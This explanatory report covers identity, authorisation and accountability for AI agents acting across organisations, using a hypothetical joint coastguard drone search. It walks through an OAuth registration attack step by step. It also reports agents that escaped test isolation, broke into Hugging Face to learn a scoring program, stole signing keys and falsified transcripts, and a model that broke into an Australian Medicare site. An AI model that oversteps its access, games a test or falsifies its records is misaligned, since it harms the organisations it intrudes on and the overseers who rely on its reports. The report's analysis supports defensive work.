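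Authentication also keeps inspectors out. Sohail wanted to check whether servers' tool descriptions contained hidden malicious instructions that an agent would read. He found nothing wrong with the seven open servers, but he couldn't scan the 63 that required authentication. A and B could avoid this by giving each other's testers a credential that lets them read the tool descriptions but not use the tools.

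### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

A server that requires a login may still give access to the wrong party. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in each server.

The most common flaw concerned dynamic client registration, which lets a program that the server has never met sign itself up. The program supplies a return address, to which the server later sends a code that the program can exchange for an access token. On 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register any return address. If B's gateway had this flaw, an attacker could use it as follows:

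1. The attacker registers a program with B's authorisation server and gives his own website as the return address.
2. He sends A's coordinator a link to B's genuine login page, with a message asking her to renew her access.
3. She logs in and approves the request.
4. B's server sends the code to the attacker's website.
5. He exchanges the code for a token and can then direct the drones that the coordinator may direct.

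The coordinator's login is real and B's server issues a valid token, so both organisations' logs would show an approved request. B could prevent the attack by accepting only return addresses that A has already given it. That would remove much of the convenience of automatic registration, but two coastguards have time to exchange a list in port.

OAuth has a protection called PKCE, which is meant to stop someone who intercepts a code from using it. The program sends the hash of a one-time secret with its login request and must reveal the secret when it exchanges the code. PKCE does not help in the attack above, because the attacker starts the request and chooses the secret. On 81 of the servers, an attacker could also omit or weaken PKCE.

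Some of the measurements cover setups close to a delegation chain between organisations. In a slightly different group of 81 MCP servers, each server sent the user on to another company's service and obtained a second permission there. Eighteen of them had at least one flaw in this connection. In 12 cases, the first step used PKCE but the second did not. In seven, an attacker could receive the user's code by altering the return address that the server had stored in the data it sent along. Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to poor coordination between systems run by different organisations, which is another reason for A and B to test their servers together.

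These 119 servers are not a random sample. The researchers started with the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, then excluded duplicates and 316 servers that strict company controls kept them from testing. Those 316 may have been better protected. The same few mistakes were clearly widespread among the servers that outsiders could test, but the results don't show that every OAuth server has a flaw.

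### How agents identify themselves to websites

An agent that uses ordinary websites does not go through an MCP server, so the website has to recognise it in another way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Seven had published stable user-agent strings (lines of text in which a program names itself) and IP address ranges. Six imitated human traffic, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

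Each method gives the website a different degree of proof:

| Method | What the website can conclude | How someone could deceive it |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The visitor claims to be a certain program | Copy the text |
| Published address range | The request came through the company's network | Send requests from inside that network |
| Signed request | The sender held a certain key | Steal or misuse the key |

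None of these methods identifies the agent's principal, so a website could not tell, even from a signed request, that C's planner was working for State A.

Staufer and colleagues compiled the index from public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. Only four of the 30 developers provided substantive corrections. The researchers found no public information for 227 of 1,350 entries, most often in the categories on safety and on how agents interact with outside services. Some agents may therefore identify themselves in undocumented ways.

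Technical studies confirm that websites often can't recognise agents. *FP-Agent* (2026) explains that many browsing agents run in a version of Chromium and send websites the same generic text as a person's browser. Voluntary identification doesn't work for these agents because their operators don't take part.

A visitor that identifies itself correctly may still be collecting the page for someone else. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers put unique markers on websites and looked for them in chatbots' answers. Anthropic's Claude repeated content that had reached it through the crawler of Brave, a separate search company. Blocking Claude's own crawler would not have kept that content from reaching it. Many of the chatbots seemed to take material from search results instead of visiting the sites.

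### Official assessments

Governments have begun to judge their own readiness, but the published statements contain few numbers. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that World Bank digital specialist Marie Eichholtzer rated how well existing public systems can answer four questions about an agent at a webinar on 11 November 2026.

| Question for a public service | Rating |
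|---|---|
| Is the person who approves the action who they claim to be? | Strong |
| On whose behalf does the agent act? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Is this action within the agent's authority? | "To be built" |

The ratings get worse as the questions move from authentication to authorisation. National identity systems can confirm who C's manager is, but B may have trouble confirming from public records that she can sign for C. Eichholtzer said that proof of this authority often rests on administrative records alone. No general public system could then confirm that C's planner was allowed to move a particular drone.

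These are one specialist's ratings for public services in general. Biometric Update's account does not list the countries behind them or explain how she chose between "partial" and "weak". Some countries, such as Finland, are ahead of the average. Finland runs a service that lets websites check in real time whether one person may act for another person or an organisation. Two states with such services could let their machines consult them before a mission, but a drone offshore would still need to carry signed evidence.

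In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said that the government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for the identity of AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), relaying a report by Breaking Defense, adds that his office planned to begin testing identity tools in the autumn. Cossa also said that agencies had moved from giving users as little access as possible to giving an agent everything it needs to work independently.

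Each American agency may have its own system for identifying agents, so his statement does not mean that they leave their agents unidentified. His office had also invested in a common identity service, which gave him a reason to stress the need for one. But his statement suggests that State A may be unable to give B a single list of its agents. B should ask which agency issues the credentials for each fleet and make separate arrangements where the answers differ.

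NIST received more than 600 formal responses to its February 2026 concept paper on agent identity. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) is the abstract of a NIST talk on what the institute learned from the responses and how they shaped its planned demonstration project, but it contains none of the conclusions. The number of responses shows strong interest from industry, but not how many respondents identify their agents well, and organisations that respond to such a paper are unlikely to be typical.

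### Surveys of organisations

Surveys can cover private systems that scanners cannot reach, but their results depend heavily on who answers. Staufer and colleagues cite a survey of 1,993 companies by the consulting firm McKinsey, conducted in June and July 2025, in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. This figure includes both companies with one trial project and companies with thousands of agents, and it does not show how any of them identify their agents. Staufer and colleagues also warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

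Surveys of a security vendor's customers have a further problem, because trouble with agents may be the reason they became customers. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 organisations have had an agent misuse a credential. If 30 per cent of those 200 buy the vendor's product, and 10 per cent of the other 800 do, the vendor has 60 customers with such an incident and 80 without. A survey of its customers would then report

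60 / (60 + 80) = 43 per cent

The true share is 20 per cent. The error can also go the other way. Customers who have bought a product for managing agents may have better controls than other organisations, and a security manager may not know about agents that colleagues set up without permission. The vendor writes the questions and gains if the answers make the problem look serious. A company where two agents share a credential and a company where all of them do will both answer "yes" to "Do any of your agents share a credential?"

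None of these scans, indexes, surveys or official statements counts fleets that several states run together. Internet scans are also a poor way to find them, since a well-run coastguard would keep its drone gateway on a private network. For the same reason, the 40.6 per cent is not a usable estimate of the share of state fleets that lack authentication.

A and B can measure their own systems much more accurately. If they exchanged complete lists of their machines and services in the search, their joint tests with invalid credentials would show exactly how many accept a request they should refuse, including any that no public search engine lists.

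## What investigations of incidents show

Investigators can trace one failure from the first unauthorised access to the day somebody took responsibility, whereas internet scans can count the servers that lack a check. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents, or intruders using stolen agent credentials, got into other organisations' systems. The companies involved supplied much of the evidence, and outsiders have verified only parts of it.

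### Salesloft Drift and the stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft. Customers gave it OAuth tokens so it could access their Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep records of their clients. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from these accounts, from 8 August 2025 or earlier until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

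Salesforce's checks produced an answer to each of the first four questions, but the first answer, that the caller was Drift, was wrong. A customer had granted the token, it covered the data, and nobody had withdrawn it. A better way to accept other organisations' credentials would not have helped, because the tokens were genuine.

Short-lived access tokens would not have helped much either, because the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without asking the customer again. Key-bound tokens would have stopped a thief who copied only the tokens, though perhaps not one who could run programs on Drift's own servers. Accepting connections only from listed network addresses is a simpler measure, and it worked in at least one case. Okta, a company that sells login systems, reported that this restriction stopped the attacker from using a Drift token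 on its Salesforce account.

A limit on quantity would also have reduced the loss. Suppose a chat agent normally reads 200 records an hour and the customer sets a limit of 1,000. In twelve days, a thief could then export at most

12 × 24 × 1,000 = 288,000 records

even if the customer stored several million.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse. They also removed Drift from Salesforce's app marketplace (Wiz, 2025). Google revoked the affected tokens for its own services and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace. Nine days after the first revocation, customers were still learning which credentials they had to replace. By then, Google's researchers had discovered that the attacker was also after tokens for other services connected to Drift, and Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to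 Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) relayed their advice to treat all of those tokens as compromised.

An online service can check a token each time someone presents it, so revocation can take effect almost immediately once the issuer acts. In the Drift incident, the delay came from discovering the theft and working out which issuers had to act. Salesforce and Google could each cancel tokens for their own services, but no one could cancel all the stolen tokens. Google therefore advised customers to review every service they had connected to Drift, replace the credentials and look for signs of intrusion.

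If C held tokens from six coastguards, a break-in at C would require at least six revocations. Each coastguard should keep its own list of the tokens it has granted to C, so that it can revoke them before C has worked out what the thief took.

### Whose agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous system of agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company knew which credentials the agents had touched but not which model the agents used. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

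The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could attack software. It had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from each other. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

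In its technical report, OpenAI sets out how the two companies discovered the connection:

1. From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, using flaws in its software and credentials that its users had accidentally made public.
2. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
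3. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems.
4. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.
5. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.
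6. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised during the exchange about the replaced credentials that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. This was nine days after the agents first obtained credentials from Hugging Face's systems and four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

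Tracing the attack on Hugging Face depended on records from both sides. Any one of the matches could have had another explanation, since thieves trade stolen credentials, several people can share a storage account, and an attacker can route traffic through someone else's server. All three together were much harder to explain any other way. Chance also played a part, because the alert on 19 July concerned activity that had not contributed to the attack.

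Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had missed earlier opportunities. After a monitoring alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that somebody had gained administrator access to the server that supplied the agents with software. They repaired the server, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

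When the agents used exposed credentials, Hugging Face's identity check identified them as uninvolved users. It did not show on whose authority the agents were acting. The agent credentials proposed in the IETF drafts would probably not have helped, because an agent using a stranger's credential does not have to present its own. Binding the users' credentials to keys would have made the exposed ones useless, but Hugging Face would still have had to fix the flaws in its software.

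The operator might have been identified sooner if, on 16 July, Hugging Face had sent hashes of its stolen credentials to companies that run large numbers of agents. The hashes would not reveal the credentials, but a company that held a copy of one could hash it and find the match. The agents had been sharing Hugging Face credentials through one of OpenAI's servers since 11 July, so an automatic search might have found the credentials four days before staff did. A and B could exchange such hashes without revealing anything else about an attack. They should investigate a match rather than treat it as proof, because an enemy could plant B's stolen credentials on one of A's machines to cause a dispute.

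Inside OpenAI, it was also hard to tell which agent had done what, because many agents used the same credential for the software server. The Australian Signals Directorate advises giving each agent its own identity. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the server used to sign its tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to give themselves administrator access again. Revoking individual credentials can't stop this, so the operator has to replace the signing key.

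The agents' own records were unreliable too. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated to make it look as if they had run different commands, though always on a small scale. A hash chain over those transcripts would have protected the false entries along with the true ones. Hugging Face's logs were more useful for checking what the agents had done there, because they came from Hugging Face rather than from the agents.

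METR's account also has limits. Its staff had about 1,300 long transcripts to examine and left much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR did not examine how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, so the account of how the two companies identified the agents involved comes mainly from OpenAI.

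OpenAI and Hugging Face both wanted to find the answer. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, in The Record, reports that OpenAI came forward and that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malice. Two states might behave differently. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. If A's boats attacked B's servers by mistake, B would have four days or more to draw its own conclusions before A found the evidence, and A might then decide to keep quiet.

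### The Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched for other affected organisations and found an intrusion from the month before. In June, the company had given an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines in Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way into the non-public part of a website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and ran commands there. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

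Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later tabled in parliament. The dates are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the model gained access.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion until OpenAI documented it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
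| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Until its security staff saw the email | 11 September | 1.5 |
| Until they took the website offline | 15 September | 4 |
| Until the Prime Minister's office learned of the intrusion | 19 September | 4 |
| Until the government announced it | 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 88 days between the intrusion and the closure of the website. For the first 54 days, nobody had read the evidence, which was among what the company describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. A tamper-evident log would not have shortened that period, because nobody had altered the records. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the intrusion and anyone else who found the flaw in the website could still exploit it.

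The email went to a public address for reporting security problems, which staff checked once a day. After reading it, they initially rated the impact as low and needed four more days to confirm the flaw and take the website offline. The government had not noticed the intrusion either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

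The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. A later OpenAI statement, published in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Services Australia was checking its own logs by then, but the minister's briefing had relied heavily on OpenAI, the operator of the intruding model.

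The first four questions did not arise at the Medicare website because the flaw let the model give the server instructions through a public page, without an account or password, so there was no credential to check. Certificates, delegation chains and attestation were irrelevant to the intrusion, which repairing the software would have prevented. Services Australia could have traced the requests to OpenAI in June if the model had signed them and somebody had been looking at the logs.

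At two other Australian agencies, the third question, whether the act was within the agent's authority, had no clear answer. A crime-mapping website in New South Wales automatically supplied visitors' browsers with a credential, and the model used the site to obtain configuration data and internal logs as well as public statistics. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health agency's reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information the agency meant to make accessible. An agent can't determine whether an act is within its authority if the owner has never set limits. Both credentials could have served their purpose with a narrower scope that gave access to nothing else.

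Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) also reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately and send regular updates. The company is also reviewing its tests back to November 2025.

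The two coastguards could prepare for this when they exchange root certificates. Each would give the other the address of an office staffed day and night, and test it before every joint operation. A first notice needs to state only the time, the machines and keys involved, and whether the activity has stopped. If the other side does not acknowledge the notice within, say, 15 minutes, the sender would phone a named officer. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, so the receiver should preserve its own logs at once and check them independently.

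### After the operator is known

Investigations can establish how a failure happened, but not how often such failures occur. These three became public because somebody detected them and then disclosed them. OpenAI might never have found the Australian intrusions if the attack on Hugging Face had not led it to review old tests. If n is the number of intrusions that a review finds and r is the share of all intrusions that it detects, the true number is about

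N = n / r

OpenAI listed four Australian agencies. If its review detects every such case, the total is four, but if it detects one in ten, there may be about forty. Nobody knows the detection rate. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents at the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log all incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious. Such logs would give a better count, but to calculate a rate, the fleet operators would also have to record their machines' flight hours and the number of requests they handled without trouble.

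The incidents also support a common objection to identity systems, that a valid identity does not ensure good conduct. The Drift tokens and the user credentials at Hugging Face were genuine. Giving every OpenAI agent a perfect certificate would not have changed what the agents tried to do. The tests in which agents overstepped their permissions without any attacker also support this objection.

The usual reply is that a known identity makes it possible to exclude an offender and seek redress. Events after the attack on Hugging Face partly support this. Until 20 July, Hugging Face could only repair its systems and report an unknown attacker to the police. Once OpenAI recognised its own agents, it blocked the test that had produced them, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. In Australia, a parliamentary committee could question one of OpenAI's executives.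 Whether the victims receive compensation depends on liability law.

The Drift case shows a weaker form of the same benefit. Google knew the thief only by a label, UNC6395, so nobody could exclude the thief by name or hold the thief accountable. But the customers knew which supplier's tokens the thief was using and could cut off that supplier.

The objection is therefore right about prevention, and the reply is right about what can happen afterwards if the evidence leads to an operator. In the attack on Hugging Face, the evidence led to an operator only because two companies compared their records. If boat 3 broke into B's gateway with somebody else's credential, B could not use A's certificates to tell whose boat it was. B would need its own logs, and A would have to be willing to search for a match.

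## Rules, liability and institutions that could back the technology

C's signature on a pledge to delete B's imagery after the search proves that C made the pledge. C could still sell the imagery the next day, and B couldn't predict that by checking the signature. The pledge is credible only if C would lose more than it would gain by breaking it, which depends on whether anyone would find out and what they could then do to C.

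### When cheating pays

Let p be the chance that somebody catches an operator cheating and makes it pay, L the amount it then loses, and G what it gains by cheating. An operator that thinks only about money has no reason to cheat if

p × L > G

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. Suppose smugglers offer C $2 million for imagery that reveals B's patrol routes. C keeps the only logs of who opened the imagery, so its chance of being caught is 5 per cent. If B catches it, C loses a contract worth $10 million. Its expected loss is 0.05 × $10 million = $0.5 million, which is less than the $2 million it would gain by selling.

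B can raise either p or L. If L is $10 million, p has to exceed 20 per cent ($2 million / $10 million). If p is 5 per cent, L has to exceed $40 million ($2 million / 0.05).

| Arrangement | p | L | Expected loss | Does selling pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's own logs, loss of one contract | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Witnessed logs and inspections added | 30% | $10 million | $3 million | No |
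| Liability, a bond and exclusion by all partners added | 5% | $45 million | $2.25 million | No |
| Some of each | 15% | $20 million | $3 million | No |

Logs, two-sided receipts and inspections make cheating easier to detect. B could also give each partner a slightly different copy of every picture, so that it could trace a leaked copy to the partner that received it. Liability, exclusion and bonds increase what a partner loses if it is caught. A bond is money that C deposits with a neutral bank and forfeits if it cheats. At 5 per cent interest, tying up $10 million for a week costs C about $9,600. A bond also works on a state, because the bank already holds the money and nobody has to collect it from a government that refuses to pay. The bank should hold the bond for some months after the search, since a contractor in its last week has no future work to lose.

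The chance p is itself a product. Say B has an 80 per cent chance of noticing the leak, a 50 per cent chance of then proving that it came from C, and a 50 per cent chance that A will then agree to punish its own contractor:

p = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 per cent

Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 25 per cent. If A agreed beforehand to an automatic penalty, p would rise to 40 per cent, without any new technology.

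Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence, because an honest operator then expects to lose money too. If q is the chance of a wrongful penalty, the condition becomes

(p − q) × L > G

If p is 30 per cent, q is 15 per cent and L is $10 million, C saves only $1.5 million by being honest, so selling for $2 million is profitable again. A scheme that treats every radio fault as cheating would therefore do harm even if it caught more cheats.

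The calculation is less reliable for A and B than for C. In a crisis, a state may value one look at a rival's patrol routes more than anything its partners can take away. B may also need A's boats too much to exclude A, and A may know this.

No penalty deters a planner that obeys a forged weather bulletin, but liability can affect how carefully C runs it. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $100,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 million accident from 3 to 1 per cent. It saves an average of

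(0.03 − 0.01) × $10 million = $200,000

a year, so it is worth buying. If C's contract caps its liability at $1 million, the safeguard saves C only $20,000, and C has a financial reason to leave it out.

### Five offices and a key

Somebody has to do the work behind p and L. A joint scheme needs five offices:

| Office | Work in the search |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Signs certificates for an operator's machines |
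| Accreditor | Decides which issuers and operators meet the entry requirements |
| Auditor | Checks at intervals that they still meet them |
| Incident investigator | Obtains logs from all sides and establishes what happened |
| Suspending authority | Cuts off an operator or a machine, and restores it |

Each state can run its own issuer. The other offices should be independent of the operators they judge. This is hard for auditors because the audited company usually pays them. DigiNotar had a valid audit when the intruder broke in.

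Aviation has a well-tested model for investigating accidents. Under ICAO's rules, an investigation exists to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. The state where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, or the state of registration if the crash was on the high seas. The states of the operator, designer and manufacturer may send representatives. If drone 20 hit B's helicopter, B would lead under almost any reading of these rules, and A's only claim to take part would be that its contractor was directing the drone. The rules also generally don't cover state aircraft, such as a coastguard's. A and B would have to include A's right to take part in their own agreement, and settle who pays in a separate procedure.

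The suspending authority needs to act quickly and suspend only the agents it means to. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Similarly, if B's records showed only that an agent "works for A", B could not suspend C's planner without also suspending A's boats. Suspensions could also lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a panel confirmed them, which would limit the harm from a false alarm.

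If the operators share a key, perhaps only to sign the list of members, they need rules for its use as well as a safe place to keep it. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages such a key for the top of the domain name system. It uses the key only at scripted, filmed ceremonies. At least three of seven volunteers from outside ICANN's staff must be present to unlock the smart cards that activate it. People who distrust ICANN can watch the recording and compare it with the script.

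A and B would have to agree on who may call a ceremony, what the key may sign, and who replaces an officer who dies or changes sides. They should also replace the key itself when members leave. Otherwise, if four shares are enough to produce a signature, four former members who kept their shares could still sign, even after the remaining members had divided the same key into new shares.

### Who could fill the offices

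One international body could accredit, audit and investigate every organisation under the same rules. This would help small states most, because they lack the staff to inspect eleven partners and the influence to make a large neighbour open its logs. The body could also keep trained investigators ready for accidents that any one coastguard would rarely see.

The main objection is that rival states will probably not give such a body power to suspend them. Recent proposals on AI more broadly support this objection. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for independent testing of the most capable AI models and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could enable verification. Biometric Update reports that 22 leaders signed it, but the United States and China did not. Five days later, Singapore proposed a UN convention, citing the International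 Telecommunication Union (ITU) as an example for technical standards and the IAEA as one for verification. It remains open whether one state would recognise another's evaluations and whether any international body would have enforcement powers. These proposals concern AI models, but a body for shared fleets would face both questions too.

An international body may also refuse to use its power. In February 2022, days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's internet domains. ICANN declined within days because it considered neutrality essential to its role. Such neutrality reassures a state that fears exclusion, but B could not count on such a body to cut off a dishonest partner.

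A club of states, such as the six-state patrol, could decide faster because its members know one another and share a task. They could divide control of any shared key and rotate the chair each year. An accused state should lose its vote, and also the chair if it holds that post. Suspension could require four of the remaining five votes, but then two friends of the accused could block it. Requiring only three would prevent that but let three states suspend a fourth against the wishes of the other two, so no threshold removes both risks.

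The stronger objection to a club is that the state hosting its offices can give it orders. SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, is a Belgian cooperative owned by its users. In March 2022 the European Union ordered it to disconnect seven Russian banks, and it had to comply. The patrol could limit any one host's power by putting its list of members in one state, its investigator in another and its backup keys in a third. States outside the club may still build a rival one, and the two clubs' machines would then operate in the same waters without a shared list of trusted keys.

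Operators can make contracts with each other without a new institution. A and C can agree on deadlines, inspection rights, a bond and a private arbitrator before the boats sail. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 states enforce arbitrators' awards, so A could pursue C's property in most of the world. But contracts bind only the parties that sign them, so a fisherman hurt by drone 20 gains nothing from a promise between A and C. They also work poorly against states, because courts generally cannot seize property that a foreign state uses for public purposes, such as a patrol boat.

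For the search, contracts are the right tool for controlling C. A and B also need a short agreement between governments that names an investigator and limits suspensions. A club becomes worthwhile when the same states patrol together every year. A world body would most plausibly write common standards and train auditors, because it could do both without the power to punish anyone.

### National and international programmes

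Governments began several programmes on agent identity in 2026. None of them obliges one state to accept another's agents.

| Programme | Stage reached | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance by CISA and partners | Published 1 May 2026 | Advice |
| China's standards for connecting agents | Published May 2026 | Recommendations |
| ITU focus group | Launched 9 July 2026; first meeting set for 30 November | None; it prepares material for standards |
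| NIST's design tenets | Published 27 October 2026 | Guidance |
| Estonia's agent code | Cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 | None unless parliament passes it |
| Verifiable legal-entity identifiers | In use since 2022 | Voluntary |

NIST took comments on its concept paper until 2 April. In October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), with ten principles for companies and consumers. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human should intervene when the stakes are higher. Systems should also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it tries to do. C's planner could then propose any route, while a fixed program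 controlled which orders C sent out.

NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans to run laboratory demonstrations with commercial products and then publish a practice guide with example designs. The tenets could help A write its contract with C, but they contain no procedure for two governments to recognise each other's issuers.

The joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is also only advice. CISA (2026), the American cyber agency that co-wrote it, lists "accountability gaps" among the new risks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that agents can obscure what caused an action, which makes it hard to establish who is liable for a bad decision. The guidance is unlikely to remain purely voluntary for contractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber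 Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), points to US procurement requirements and advises companies to build records they could later use to defend their precautions. If A copied the guidance into C's contract, C would have to follow it.

The ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, has the widest membership. Its group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents started with the backing of 54 governments, according to Biometric Update. ITU lists co-chairs from Thales and Cognizant, and vice-chairs from China's Huawei and the American firm Knostic. The group scheduled its first meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 in Paris, and its second for late January in Geneva. It plans to produce common definitions, reference designs, ways to make credentials work together and criteria for assessing agents, according to IT-Online's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour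 and identity* (2026).

The ITU usually gathers experts in a focus group before any formal standard exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*. This one reports to Study Group 17, which writes the ITU's security standards and, according to Biometric Update, increased its work items on agents from eight to 25 in a year. An ITU standard is not binding until a state writes it into law or an operator puts it in a contract. Its value to A and B would be its shared definitions, which would leave their officials fewer terms to negotiate.

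China has moved faster with its GB/Z 185 series, which covers how agents receive identity codes, describe themselves, find each other, interact and use tools. The newspaper Science and Technology Daily reports eight documents, officially classed as technical guidance, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026), while the Russian site iXBT counts seven in *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (2026). The documents cover the suspension, restoration and revocation of an agent's identity, and call for agents to authenticate before they interact.

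At a conference in Beijing in July, officials issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, report plans for English, Russian and Arabic versions and for cooperation with the South-East Asian countries of ASEAN. If A adopted the Chinese codes and B followed NIST's tenets, each could keep its own system and certify the other's root, but their officials would have to match the two sets of terms by hand.

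Estonia is the only country covered here that has put agent identity into a bill, which has since been narrowed. In June its prime minister announced identities for agents that act for people or companies, with limits such as viewing data without changing it or spending up to a set amount (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). In August, Estonia's former government chief information officer described a draft design in a personal account, *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026). A person would receive a second code, linked to their own and recognisable as a machine's, and would attach permissions to it, much as an Estonian company already lets an accountant file its taxes under her own name. The linked code would stay the same even if the software changed from day to day.

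By autumn the government had dropped companies from the first stage and limited each person to one agent, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, so C could not register its planner. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, called the bill dangerous. Its development manager said that registration achieves nothing unless the agent can also authenticate itself as strongly as a person with an identity card. He is right about the search, because drone 20 could not use a code that anyone can copy to tell the planner from an impostor. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, but the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026).

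### Naming the company behind a key

B cannot learn from any of these programmes which company it could sue if planner 4 caused a collision. The legal-entity identifier (LEI) was designed for a similar problem in finance. When the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which companies owed money to which parts of it. An LEI is a 20-character code for one legal entity, linked to a public record of its name, address and, where available, owners. Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to have a corporate client's LEI before trading on its behalf.

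Anyone can copy the code, so it authenticates nobody. The verifiable version, or vLEI, adds signed credentials. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) in Switzerland approves issuers, an issuer gives C a credential for its LEI, and C's officers receive credentials for their roles. An officer could then sign a credential for planner 4:

GLEIF → issuer → C → C's operations director → planner 4

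B could follow this chain to a registered company and a named person. It would still need A's signature to know that C was working for A, and its own policy to decide what the planner may do.

GLEIF's structure is also a working example of how to separate oversight, accreditation and issuance. A committee of public authorities from many countries oversees the foundation, which accredits issuers that compete for customers. No comparable body checks whether those customers run their machines safely. The records can be out of date because companies must renew them every year and many do not.

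### When a contractor's agent acts for a state

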